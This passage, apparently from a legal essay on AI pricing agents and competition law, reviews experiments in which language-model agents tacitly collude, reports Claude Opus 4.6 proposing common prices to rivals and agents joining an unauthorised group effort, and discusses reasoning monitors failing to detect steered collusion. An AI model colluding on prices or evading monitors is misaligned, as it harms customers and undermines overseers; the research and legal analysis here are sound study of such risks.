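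Calvano and colleagues argued that Q-learning programs punish price cuts. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both later returned to the high price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises similar evidence for language models, whose notes mention a fear of price wars and whose responses to a rival's price cut resemble retaliation.

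*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes this reading of the Q-learning results. It cites a test in Calvano and colleagues' own paper that gave new partners to programs that had learned together. Profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20% before partly recovering. A general habit of punishing cheats should have carried over to new partners better than that, although Calvano and colleagues took the fall to mean that each pair had worked out its own way of coordinating. Other researchers have obtained high prices from simpler algorithms that cannot punish anyone. One explanation is that two programs learning at the same time make the same errors about which prices are profitable, so each reinforces the other's mistake.

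The best test so far comes from Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, who observed how a rival responds to cheating instead of inferring it from past prices:

1. They pause a simulated market with two firms and make a copy of it, including the agents' histories and all the random numbers still to come.
2. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price for a single period, for example by 10%.
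3. They let both markets continue and compare the other firm's prices in the two.
4. They count the response as punishment only if the other firm cuts by more than it would to maximise its immediate profit, and if the cut leaves the cheat worse off.

The Q-learning programs punished price cuts. They answered a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and cheating lost money, though punishment may not be what raised prices in the first place. Of nine language-model pricing agents working only from instructions, only GPT-5.2 punished, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. The others had mostly settled on simple rules that ignored what their rival did.

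Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices. A model trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed amount to its costs, which left prices near the competitive level. One trained against a rival that always copied its last price learned to keep prices high, and one trained against a rival that regularly undercut it learned to match each cut. When Tran and Yu paired each of the last two models with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone would not have distinguished them. But the first pair did not respond to undercutting at all, while the second matched a 10% cut in full. Even so, undercutting lost money in only four of the nine versions of the model trained to match cuts, and small cuts were still profitable.

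Lee's figures fit the sceptical view fairly well. After period 30, a Gemini firm that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude firm 18%, so a firm that undercut its rival would often have gone unpunished.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, argue against attributing all of the models' behaviour to incompetence. In their simulation, firms chose how much to produce and invest. The language models competed properly against opponents programmed to maximise their immediate profit, and they invested nearly the right amounts. They held back production only when they competed against each other, which is hard to explain if they did not understand the market. This does not show that they were enforcing a cartel, because a model can understand a market without threatening its competitors.

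For instructed language models, the evidence currently favours habit over retaliation as the explanation for high prices. The distinction matters more for remedies than for liability in the United States, where tacit collusion is lawful whether or not the firms retaliate. If high prices depended on retaliation, hiding each firm's prices from its rivals would make high prices harder to sustain. A habit built into a model's weights might persist even then, in which case the remedy would have to change the model or the way firms use it.

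### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Since American law requires an agreement, a plaintiff would search the agents' written reasoning for evidence of one. Courts have convicted many human price-fixers using emails and minutes. An agent's writing about keeping prices stable "cooperatively" seems to be similar evidence, and in Lee's experiment the Gemini and Claude agents used words such as "cooperate" or "coordinate" in about half of all periods.

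But what the agents wrote often didn't match how they priced. The GPT agents hardly ever wrote about cooperation or collusion, yet they charged the highest prices in the experiment. DeepSeek agents that had cut their prices almost to the competitive level still described the result as tacit collusion. Tran and Yu found that several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

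Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether nine models' written reasoning reflected what they were doing. The most collusive model's reasoning was accurate about its intent to cooperate but not about how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning was most accurate about how it set its prices also charged more than the competitive price. Accurate reasoning therefore does not guarantee competitive prices, and a log that correctly records an intent to cooperate may not explain how the model set its prices.

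The strongest evidence comes from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). The researchers altered the internal activity of a small DeepSeek model while it reasoned, pushing it towards competition in some runs and towards collusion in others. The index rose from 0.01 to 0.78. A second model read the reasoning from each run, but its estimate of the probability that the agent was colluding stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven models acting as judges did no better. The gap between reasoning and conduct might be smaller in a model that nobody had deliberately altered.

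A model's written reasoning can still give an investigator a lead, particularly if it mentions a message from a competitor, but it is unreliable as proof of intent. One owner could face an accusation because a model used the word "collude" while competing normally, and another could produce logs with no sign of collusion from a market where prices were close to a monopolist's. Even an accurate log would show only what one company's copy was doing, and a plaintiff in the second version of the example has to show a connection among twenty owners.

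### Forbidding collusion and fining it

An owner worried about liability might tell its copy not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Institutional AI*. In their simulation, two firms each decided how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply, and the firms tended to divide the market, each leaving one product largely to the other. This division was severe in 50% of 90 runs with no rules and in 44.4% with written instructions that forbade collusion and market division. That difference is too small to be good evidence that the instructions helped. One model, GPT-5 Mini, divided the market more with the instructions than without them.

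In a third set of runs, a separate program monitored the firms' output and imposed penalties when it detected a divided market. It began with warnings, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm. Severe division fell to 5.6% of runs. To deter firms, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty must be at least as large as the gain. If dividing the market brings a firm an extra $100 and the program detects it half the time, the penalty has to be at least $200.

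The improvement is probably real, but the measure overstates it. The program fined firms for specialisation and concentration, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues judged its success by the same two things. The researchers acknowledge that firms may learn to satisfy such a measure without competing harder. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines.

Mixed pairs of models divided the market about as often as identical pairs did, which agrees with Lee's overall result.

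Other experiments found instructions more effective and fines less effective. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, telling a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion cut the index from 0.44 to 0.19, but the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, so customers paid more even though the firms made less money. The newer GPT-5.4 responded better to a similar instruction.

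When the same researchers added an agent that could fine the firms, the index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. The fines were only a few per cent of profits, much less than the penalties in *Institutional AI*, which may be enough to explain the difference in results. Deshpande and Jacobson tried a more direct rule, requiring the few largest firms to choose the output that maximised their immediate profit. Prices returned to the competitive level even though the rule did not apply to the smaller firms.

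Neither of the remedies that worked resembles an ordinary competition case. The program in *Institutional AI* fined firms within a few rounds for the shape of the market, whereas an enforcer using Section 1 would have to prove an agreement. An owner can already give the instruction not to collude, and would no doubt show it to the court, but it is the measure with the least dependable effect on prices.

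### Evidence from outside pricing games

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, which Assad and colleagues (2024) studied after pricing software became widely available there. According to Lee's summary, where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted software, but not when only one had. The researchers could not see which stations had bought software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. The study therefore does not show whether it mattered that two stations used the same product. The software was also much simpler than a language model. Still, the finding makes it harder to dismiss the experimental results as artefacts of an artificial market.

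Agents that can send messages may collude by explicitly agreeing on prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, lets competing agents operate vending machines and email one another. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its competitors, which then raised theirs. The same exchange between human managers would be a clear case of price-fixing, and the emails would give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement, which copies that don't communicate never produce.

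The second version of the example assumes that the copies do not communicate, which may be hard to guarantee. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined an unauthorised group effort during testing.

Competition authorities were discussing these risks before language models could set prices. In *Pricing algorithms* (2018), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority thought the most immediate danger was that many firms in an industry would use the same supplier's algorithm, creating a hub-and-spoke structure. It was less sure that separate algorithms would learn to collude on their own. It expected algorithms to cause the most problems in markets where people could already coordinate easily.

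The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, was more concerned about markets with many firms. Its paper *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) suggested that fast, automatic pricing could make tacit collusion possible even there, and asked whether the legal concept of an agreement would need to change. A market of twenty equal companies would be one such market. Lee's experiment had at most four firms and Keppo and colleagues' had at most five, so neither establishes whether twenty copies of one model would keep their prices up.

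## Dominance held jointly: the Airtours case

Under the European doctrine of collective dominance, several separate firms can hold a dominant position together. The doctrine suits the twenty companies that share a market better than the rules on agreements do, because it does not require an agreement or any contact between their copies of the model. The EU courts set out its conditions in Airtours, a case about package holidays.

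In April 1999 the British tour operator Airtours offered to buy a competitor, First Choice. The European Commission calculated that Thomson had 27% of British sales of short-haul package holidays, Airtours 21%, Thomas Cook 20% and First Choice 11%. Several hundred small operators shared the rest. The merger would have raised the HHI by 2 × 21 × 11 = 462, to more than 2,150, enough to trigger today's American presumption against a merger. But at that time the Commission could block a merger only if it created or strengthened a dominant position, and the merged company's share of about 32% would have been too small to make it dominant alone. The Commission therefore argued that the three remaining large companies would be dominant together, and prohibited the deal in September 1999.

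Tour operators decide about eighteen months before a season how many holidays to offer. The Commission argued that if each of the three offered somewhat fewer than demand justified, expecting the others to do the same, prices would rise. It did not claim that they would fix prices.

In the Court of First Instance's *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the judges accepted that this could amount to collective dominance. In a market with few sellers, they said, mutual dependence can link firms closely enough, without an agreement or a concerted practice. But the Commission has to prove three things:

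1. Each firm can see, quickly and precisely enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
2. Each firm has a lasting reason to keep to it, because the others would respond to a deviation in a way that wiped out the gain.
3. Competitors outside the group, and customers, could not undo the result.

The judges found that the Commission had proved none of the conditions for joint dominance, and annulled its prohibition of the merger. Airtours served about 50 destinations from 21 British airports, which made over 1,000 combinations, and it changed them every season. For summer 1999 it increased its holidays in Fuerteventura by 19%, but cut departures from Manchester by 13% and raised those from Cardiff by 42%. Competitors could hardly tell from these changes whether Airtours was limiting the number of holidays it sold. Demand was also volatile, so a company that added holidays might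 have been abandoning a shared policy of restricting supply, or might simply have expected more customers that summer.

Punishment would have been slow and weak. Once the selling season had begun, an operator could add at most about 10% to its capacity, and the holidays added late would have had inconvenient flights and poor rooms. Thomson and Thomas Cook could have stopped promoting Airtours in their travel agencies, but those agencies sold only 16% of its holidays. Small operators could compete without matching the large ones in size, because they only had to book the seats and hotel beds that the large ones left free, and British holidaymakers quickly noticed lower prices.

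The judgment set a high standard of proof. In 2007 the Commission allowed the same four companies to become two.

### Twenty copies under the same conditions

The twenty companies would find it much easier to watch one another than the tour operators did, as long as they advertise their prices. A copy of the model can read nineteen price lists in seconds. It may also be able to predict a rival's next price by working out what it would charge in the rival's place, since a copy with the same weights will set that price. The tour operators were hard to predict partly because each planned its capacity on its own subjective assessment of the coming season, whereas all twenty companies' assessments would come from one model.

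But the court required each firm to have a means of knowing what the others actually do, and a good guess might not be enough. Running a copy of the same model doesn't show a firm what instructions a rival's owner has given, or even whether the rival still uses the model. In many industries sellers also negotiate discounts privately.

Retaliation could come within minutes of a price cut, but it is doubtful that it would come at all, because most language models in the pricing experiments did not punish a rival that undercut them. This exposes a gap in the doctrine. If twenty copies charge high prices out of habit, customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel that punishes undercutting, yet the Commission could not show that undercutting is unprofitable. The Commission could reply that the condition is about whether high prices will last, and that a habit built into a model's weights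 may last longer than a threat. That reply is weak because owners can override the habit. In the twenty-firm calculation based on Lee's demand formula, a firm that undercut the rest earned five times as much. An owner who notices this can tell its copy to cut prices, and has no reason to stop if the other copies do not respond.

Outsiders are less of a threat than they were in the holiday market, because the twenty companies supply the whole market and no small competitors are ready to expand. New companies could enter, particularly if AI makes it cheap to start one. But if the model runs companies better than anything else available, a newcomer will probably license it too, and the same model will then run all twenty-one companies.

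The number of companies is the biggest obstacle to proving joint dominance. The court was not persuaded in Airtours even though the Commission pointed out that the merger would reduce the pairs of large competitors from six to three, making it easier to spot a company departing from the coordinated conduct. Twenty companies would form 190 pairs, so the Commission would have to convince a court that counting companies is misleading when one model makes all their decisions. The Court of Justice left some room for this argument in *Impala* (2008), a case about a record company merger, when it warned against checking each Airtours condition mechanically without considering how the supposed coordination works as a whole.

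Airtours was also a merger case, but the twenty companies have not merged. Langer (2003), in *Case T-342/99 Airtours v. Commission*, notes that authorities generally prefer to use merger control in markets of this kind, because Articles 101 and 102 are of limited use against them. Without a merger, the Commission has only those two articles. British authorities, however, can investigate a whole market without proving that anyone broke the law.

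### Whether a shared model links the firms

The leading judgment on collective dominance under Article 102 is the Court of Justice's *Compagnie Maritime Belge Transports v Commission* (2000). It concerned Cewal, a group of shipping lines serving the route between North Sea ports and what was then Zaire. EU law allowed such groups to charge common rates. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Maritime Belge Transports SA v. Commission*, Cewal had a 90% market share and one competitor.

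Cewal's members tried to drive that competitor out. They pressed the Zairean freight authority to enforce an agreement that reserved all cargo for them. They matched or undercut the competitor's rates on ships sailing on or near the same dates, a practice known as "fighting ships". They also gave rebates to customers who shipped everything with Cewal and kept blacklists of those who did not.

The court set out a three-step test to determine whether the firms present themselves or act together on a particular market as a "collective entity", whether that entity is dominant, and whether it has abused its position. The court upheld the findings of abuse but annulled the fines on procedural grounds. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 April 2004* (2005) then imposed a new fine of €3.4 million on Compagnie Maritime Belge.

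An agreement between firms does not by itself make them a collective entity. Soulier Avocats' *End of the Corsican cement legal saga* describes how the cement makers Lafarge and Vicat escaped a fine on that ground in a Paris appeals court in 2010. An agreement is not essential either, because the Court of Justice said that a finding of collective dominance could rest on "other connecting factors" and on the structure of the market.

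The court left the list of factors open, so a common model could be one of them. It affects every decision the companies make, which most shipping agreements do not. But to be jointly dominant, the companies must also deal with customers and competitors as one entity. Cewal's members charged common rates under a common name, while the twenty companies have different names and may not know they share a model.

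Airtours' treatment of business links is a further difficulty. The large tour operators bought airline seats from one another and sold one another's holidays, and the Commission called these strong economic links. The Court of First Instance held that, without more evidence, such dealings were no more a sign of interdependence than of independence. Buying software from the same supplier is a weaker link than buying seats from a competitor. The Commission would therefore do better to use the model to explain how the companies can predict and match one another than to present it as a link in its own right.

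Common rules can also link firms. Laurent Piau, a French football agent, challenged the licensing rules for agents issued by FIFA, football's world governing body. In 2005 the Court of First Instance reasoned that these rules could link the clubs' conduct so closely that the clubs faced agents as a collective entity. According to *The Laurent Piau case*, the court described FIFA as an emanation of the clubs and considered it dominant in the market for agents' services. It found no abuse, because the rules set standards for agents without limiting their number. A pricing model also guides the conduct of everyone who uses it, but the twenty owners can ignore it whenever they like. Unlike the clubs, they don't belong to an organisation that writes the rules and can punish those who break them.

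Even if the Commission proved collective dominance, it would still have to prove an abuse. In the shipping case it could point to a campaign against one competitor. Twenty copies that only keep prices high have excluded nobody, so the Commission would have to rely on the ban on unfair prices. It would have a better case if the copies all cut prices wherever a newcomer appeared and raised them again after it left, since that would closely resemble the use of fighting ships. Copies that pursue a shared aim, as in the third version of the example, seem more likely to do this than copies that each serve a different owner.

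### One monopolist in American law

The United States has no equivalent doctrine. Under *Grinnell*, monopolisation under Section 2 requires monopoly power, which usually means a large market share. Grinnell itself had 87%. In *Alcoa*, Judge Hand thought 90% was enough for a monopoly, about 60% doubtful and 33% certainly too little. American courts generally refuse to add several firms' shares together to reach such figures. Section 2 also covers conspiracies to monopolise, but these require an agreement.

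In 1972, the Federal Trade Commission tried to establish a theory of "shared monopoly" by bringing a case against Kellogg, General Mills, General Foods and Quaker Oats, which together sold about 90% of American breakfast cereal. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 1981, and the FTC let the dismissal stand.

The FTC had relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements or monopolies. It used the same section against Du Pont and Ethyl, the two largest of the four makers of lead additives for petrol. Both announced price rises well in advance, quoted prices that included delivery, and promised customers that nobody else would pay less. The FTC found no agreement but argued that these practices made it easier for the four companies to match one another's prices.

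In *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), usually called the Ethyl case, the Second Circuit overturned the FTC's order. The court held that, without an agreement, the FTC must show at least that a firm had an anticompetitive purpose or no independent legitimate business reason for its conduct. Ethyl had begun some of the practices when it was the only seller and had nobody to coordinate with.

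The owners of the twenty companies would pass that test easily, because wanting to run a company well is a legitimate reason to license a good model. The FTC might succeed against an owner whose emails showed that it chose the model because competitors' copies would not undercut its company's prices.

In November 2022 the FTC issued a policy statement that read Section 5 much more broadly. Its examples of unfair methods included practices that facilitate tacit coordination, and conduct that harms competition only in combination with other conduct. The second example would help against twenty small licences that each look harmless. The FTC's new leadership had not withdrawn the statement by mid-2025, but it does little to remove the obstacle. A policy statement does not bind judges, and a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national company could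 take its case to the court that decided Ethyl.

American judges have also doubted that they could remedy tacit coordination. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988) how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its rivals' likely reactions. A human manager can hardly avoid considering those reactions, but it is at least possible to write the instruction into a pricing model and check the results. A similar rule worked in Deshpande and Jacobson's simulation. Breyer's objection is therefore weaker when software sets the prices, although no court has yet said so.

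### The developer as a dominant firm

The developer of the model is a single firm, and it knows which companies are its customers. It may also become dominant in its own market. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, argue that the market for AI agents may tip towards one or a few suppliers, through a cycle with four stages:

1. Many users let the same agent buy or sell for them.
2. The agent can then bargain on behalf of all of them and threaten to take all their business elsewhere.
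3. It obtains better terms than agents with fewer users.
4. Those terms attract more users, which strengthens its bargaining position further.

A supplier could eventually beat its competitors through size even if their technology was as good. This argument is theoretical and not based on market data. It also depends on the agent combining its users' decisions, which the isolated copies in the second version of the example do not do. Those companies would need another reason to all choose one supplier, such as better or cheaper decisions. Suarez, Berger and colleagues wrote in *Agentic AI* (June 2025) that no firm yet had a dominant share of the market for agents.

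Competition law has well-tested rules against a dominant developer that shuts out other developers. Suarez and colleagues compare this risk to Google's conduct in search, where an American judge found that the company had unlawfully maintained its monopoly by paying billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine. The judge's September 2025 remedy also bars exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini assistant. VBB (2026) reports that the European Court of Justice upheld a €4.125 billion fine over Google's Android phone software. The court also confirmed that the Commission does not always have to show what would have happened without the conduct, or that the conduct could have excluded an equally efficient competitor.

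Such cases protect competition between models, but they might not lower prices in the market that the twenty companies supply, because mixing different models did not reliably lower prices in the pricing experiments.

Holding the developer liable for its customers' prices would be much harder. In the United States, the Justice Department accused RealPage under Section 2 of excluding other software makers, and high rents alone would not have supported that claim. The text of Article 102 gives the Commission a slightly stronger basis, because it prohibits "directly or indirectly imposing unfair purchase or selling prices". A developer whose model sets every price in a market arguably does this indirectly.

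A recent football case helps that argument a little by showing that a firm can be dominant in a market because it controls how others behave there. The Court of Justice held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026) that FIFA may be dominant in the markets for agents' services and for employing players and coaches because it regulates those markets and can impose sanctions in them. The court left it to a German court to decide whether FIFA had abused that position. Skadden's *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance of Ancillary Services* (2026) adds that a dominant sports association can commit an exclusionary abuse even if the effects fall in markets where it does not operate.

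The comparison is limited because an agent who defies FIFA may lose the licence they need to work, whereas an owner who rejects the model's price loses only the benefit of its advice. The owner also writes the copy's instructions and keeps the profit. Agranat and Gal point out that jurisdictions that prohibit exploiting customers enforce the ban only in extreme cases. The argument would be stronger if the developer took a share of its clients' profits, forbade them to override the model, and knew from its own tests that the copies avoided undercutting one another.

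If no human directs the companies, the developer may be the only firm involved with people a court can question. That does not make it liable, since a firm does not abuse a dominant position merely because its product later acts in a way nobody at the firm intended.

### Five per cent of twenty markets

None of these rules covers the other twenty companies, each with 5% of a different market. Collective dominance has to exist on a particular market, and no two of these companies share one. If any of them raised its prices, its customers could buy from its competitors. A Section 2 claim would fail for the same reason, even if one person owned all twenty.

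Agranat and Gal identify one way small positions could add up. They imagine an agent that represents 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, and bargains with a shop that sells all three. No single share would count as dominance, but the shop would have to consider losing all that business at once.

Their example overstates the agent's power. If the shop sells equal amounts of the three goods, the agent accounts for 15% of its sales, the average of the three shares rather than their sum. Similarly, a shop that bought equal amounts of twenty products, and took 5% of each from companies run by the model, would depend on the model for 5% of its supplies. Losing those supplies would be a nuisance, but the shop could probably replace them.

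The group could still become very large. If the model ran one company in every market in a country, each with a 5% share, the companies would together make 5% of the country's sales, but none would hold a dominant position in its market under American or European law.

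## Influence without majority ownership: Texas v. BlackRock and Microsoft's AI partnerships

Merger law can apply to companies that are far from dominant, and in the United States it can apply even when the buyer does not gain control. Two recent disputes concern how much influence is enough for it to apply. In one, American states accuse three fund managers of using minority stakes in coal companies to hold down production. In the other, Britain's competition authority had to decide whether Microsoft's dealings with two AI companies, Inflection and OpenAI, counted as mergers, although Microsoft had not bought a majority of either.

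### Minority stakes in nine coal companies

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and two more states joined in January 2025. The three firms invest other people's savings, largely through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list and so hold stakes in companies that compete with each other. Together the firms held between 24.94% and 34.19% of each of seven publicly traded coal producers, and 10.85% and 8.30% of two others.

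According to the states, the managers joined climate initiatives that committed them to pushing companies towards net zero emissions, then used votes and meetings to press the coal companies to mine less. The states say the reduced supply raised coal prices and electricity bills. The complaint covers thermal coal, which power stations burn, and coal from the South Powder River Basin. Baker McKenzie's *FTC and DOJ File Joint Statement of Interest* puts the coal companies' shares of these markets at 46% and 63.5%.

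Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to buying "any part" of another company's stock, so it can reach minority stakes. It also covers harm to competition from using the stock "by the voting or granting of proxies or otherwise". An exemption protects anyone who buys stock solely for investment and does not use it to lessen, or try to lessen, competition. The managers relied on that exemption, describing themselves as passive investors.

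The FTC and the Justice Department supported the states in a May 2025 court filing. The FTC said that asset managers can be liable under Section 7 when they use stock in several competitors for anticompetitive ends. The Justice Department called the filing the agencies' first formal statement in federal court on common shareholdings. The agencies accepted that asset managers may discuss good governance with directors, but not discourage competition among companies whose shares they hold.

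On 1 August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let nearly all the claims go ahead (*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). As in the hotel cases, Judge Jeremy Kernodle had to assume the allegations were true.

The managers argued that the states had not linked any harm to a particular purchase of shares. Kernodle replied that "acquisition" in Section 7 includes holding shares as well as buying them. He relied on *United States v. du Pont* (1957), in which the chemical company du Pont built up a 23% stake in General Motors and used it to win orders for paint and fabrics. The government sued about thirty years after the purchases, and the Supreme Court judged the whole stake by its effects at the time of the suit.

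The managers did not need control either. In *du Pont* a 23% stake was enough, partly because the other shares were widely scattered. Kernodle noted that the three managers' combined stakes exceeded 23% in all but two of the coal companies. But du Pont was a single shareholder, so the comparison depends on treating the three managers as acting together. Combined stakes of 25% to 34%, divided equally, come to about 8% to 11% each.

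To show how the managers used their shares, the court cited BlackRock's and State Street's votes against coal company directors over climate disclosures, and Vanguard's meetings with at least four of the companies. These allegations were also enough, for now, to take the managers outside the exemption. Kernodle stressed that owning competitors was not in itself the alleged offence. He knew of no court that had decided whether common ownership could ever violate Section 7.

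As evidence of harm, the states pointed out that the price of thermal coal rose by 25.5% between 2019 and 2022 while the nine companies' output fell by 19.2%. In the South Powder River Basin, the price rose by 21.2% and the companies' output fell by 18.2%, while privately held producers, in which the managers had no shares, mined 6.1% more. The managers answered that the comparison should start in 2020, and from that year output rose. The judge left this dispute to a later stage. The contrast with the private producers is the states' best evidence but not conclusive, since public and private companies may differ in debt, the age of their mines and how much cash their shareholders expect.

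The states also claimed under Section 1 that the managers had agreed to pressure the coal companies. They had no direct evidence, but BlackRock and Vanguard had joined one of the climate initiatives on the same day, State Street had joined a few weeks later, and all three had made similar public statements. Kernodle also cited the managers' shared moral and financial motives and their demands for information about future output. He found an agreement plausible but called it "a close call". He would treat an agreement among the coal companies themselves as automatically illegal, but he declined to treat this one that way because courts had no experience of investors agreeing to pressure competitors in another industry.

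### What has happened since

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting any unlawful act. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and follow "passivity commitments" for five years, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. Under these commitments, it will not tell companies how to cut emissions, try to influence them by threatening to sell their shares, nominate directors, or submit shareholder proposals. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) adds that Vanguard must offer investors a say over proxy votes in funds that hold at least half of its US equity fund assets, and must help the states against the other two managers. The *Settlement Agreement* (Missouri Attorney General's Office, 2026) limits the commitments to Vanguard's US funds.

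Analyses differ on how much Vanguard gave up. Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) points out that securities regulators already restricted much of this conduct, and that Vanguard can still vote and talk to directors. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) emphasizes a stricter limit, which is that Vanguard may not oppose a director, or threaten to, to change a company's environmental or social conduct.

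BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the lawsuit, and State Street told ESG Dive that there had been no collusion over coal prices. In March 2026 the two managers asked the judge to rule for them on some of the claims. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for people who had bought coal power indirectly (MLex, *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation*, 2026). Federal law generally gives damages only to direct buyers, but some states' laws also give them to indirect buyers. The managers objected that too many other markets and companies stood between their investments and household electricity prices (Perera, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*, 2026).

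A similar objection had defeated most of Michigan's claims against the oil companies, but Iowa's and Nebraska's claims survived it in part. Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, reported on 2 November that the judge had narrowed the case but let both states continue on behalf of their electricity consumers. NTD's *Vanguard, World's 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* gives 2028 as the target for a trial.

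### An index that counts common owners

Kernodle did not have to decide whether common ownership raises prices when the owners do nothing. Economists have argued about this for years, usually with a modified version of the HHI, known as the MHHI. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out the version most researchers use in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000):

MHHI = Σ_j s_j² + Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} s_j s_k × (Σ_i γ_ij β_ik) / (Σ_i γ_ij β_ij)

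The symbols mean:

- s_j and s_k are the percentage market shares of two different firms, j and k.
- β_ij is the fraction of firm j's profits that belongs to shareholder i, and β_ik is the same shareholder's fraction of firm k's profits.
- γ_ij is shareholder i's weight in firm j's decisions. Researchers commonly set it equal to the shareholder's fraction of the votes.

The first term is the ordinary HHI. The second, often called the MHHI delta, accounts for common ownership. The fraction inside it measures how much firm j's managers value a dollar of firm k's profit compared with a dollar of their own firm's profit, if they serve shareholders in proportion to their weight. If no shareholder owns stakes in more than one of the firms, the fraction is always zero and the MHHI equals the HHI.

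Suppose two firms each have half of a market. One investor holds 20% of both, and thousands of tiny shareholders own the rest of each. The HHI is 50² + 50² = 5,000. The investor adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Each tiny shareholder adds practically nothing to the bottom, because its stake is squared. The fraction is therefore 0.04/0.04 = 1, and the delta is 2 × 50 × 50 × 1 = 5,000. The MHHI is 10,000, the figure for a monopoly, although the investor owns only a fifth of each firm.

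In a standard model where firms choose how much to produce, the average profit margin, as a fraction of price, is MHHI / (10,000 × e), where e is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly customers react to price. If e is 2, an MHHI of 5,000 gives a margin of 25%, and an MHHI of 10,000 gives 50%.

This result depends heavily on the other shareholders. If a different unrelated person owned the remaining 80% of each firm, the bottom of the fraction would be 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The fraction would fall to 0.06 and the MHHI to about 5,300. But an investor with only 1% of each firm would still produce an MHHI of 10,000 if the other shareholders were small enough. It is hard to believe that managers would run a company for the benefit of a 1% shareholder and ignore the other 99%. The formula implies this because it gives scattered shareholders no weight, even though they all want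 their own firm to earn a higher profit.

### The airline study and its critics

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied the index to American airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). Large fund managers were among the biggest shareholders of several competing airlines. The researchers found that, from 2001 to 2014, fares on individual routes tended to rise where the MHHI delta rose. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners.

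Fares and common ownership might move together because of some other factor, so the researchers also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors. That deal combined two large sets of airline shares for reasons that had little to do with fares on any particular route. Fares rose more on the routes where the deal would have increased common ownership most.

Critics have focused on the index's use of market shares. In the two-firm example, where the fraction is 1, if one airline cuts its fares and its share grows from 50% to 90%, the delta falls from 5,000 to 2 × 90 × 10 = 1,800. Fares and the delta fall together even though ownership hasn't changed. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone argued in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022) that the market shares, not the ownership figures, produced the correlation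 with fares. They also showed that the results were sensitive to assumptions about who controlled airlines in bankruptcy, which several large carriers went through in those years. An earlier paper by Pauline Kennedy and colleagues, *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017), measured owners' incentives without using the index and found no evidence that those incentives raised fares.

Another objection was that nobody had shown how a fund manager with a few per cent of an airline would affect ticket prices on a given route. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz offered an answer in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023). They found that executives' pay depended less on their own company's results where competitors shared more owners. Executives with less to gain from beating their competitors may compete less, even if no shareholder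 asks them to.

The evidence on airlines is too contested to support a general rule against owning shares in competing companies. The coal case doesn't depend on that evidence because the states allege specific votes and meetings. For the same reason, Vanguard's settlement cannot resolve economists' disagreement about whether common ownership reduces competition. If it does so through executives' pay, or because managers know who owns their companies, a promise to be passive would not prevent it.

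The MHHI would be of little use for measuring the influence of a shared model. If forty unrelated people own the forty companies, no owner has a stake in any other company, and the index for the market that twenty of them supply stays at 500. Giving all the decision-making weight to the model's supplier would not help if the supplier receives a fixed fee, because it then has no share of the companies' profits. Every β for the supplier is zero, and the fraction becomes 0/0. The index is based on the assumption that whoever controls a company wants its profits, so it cannot measure the influence of a controller with some other aim.

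### Hiring Inflection's team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and almost all of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had built a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and reportedly paid about $650 million in total. Inflection remained a separate company with its own shareholders.

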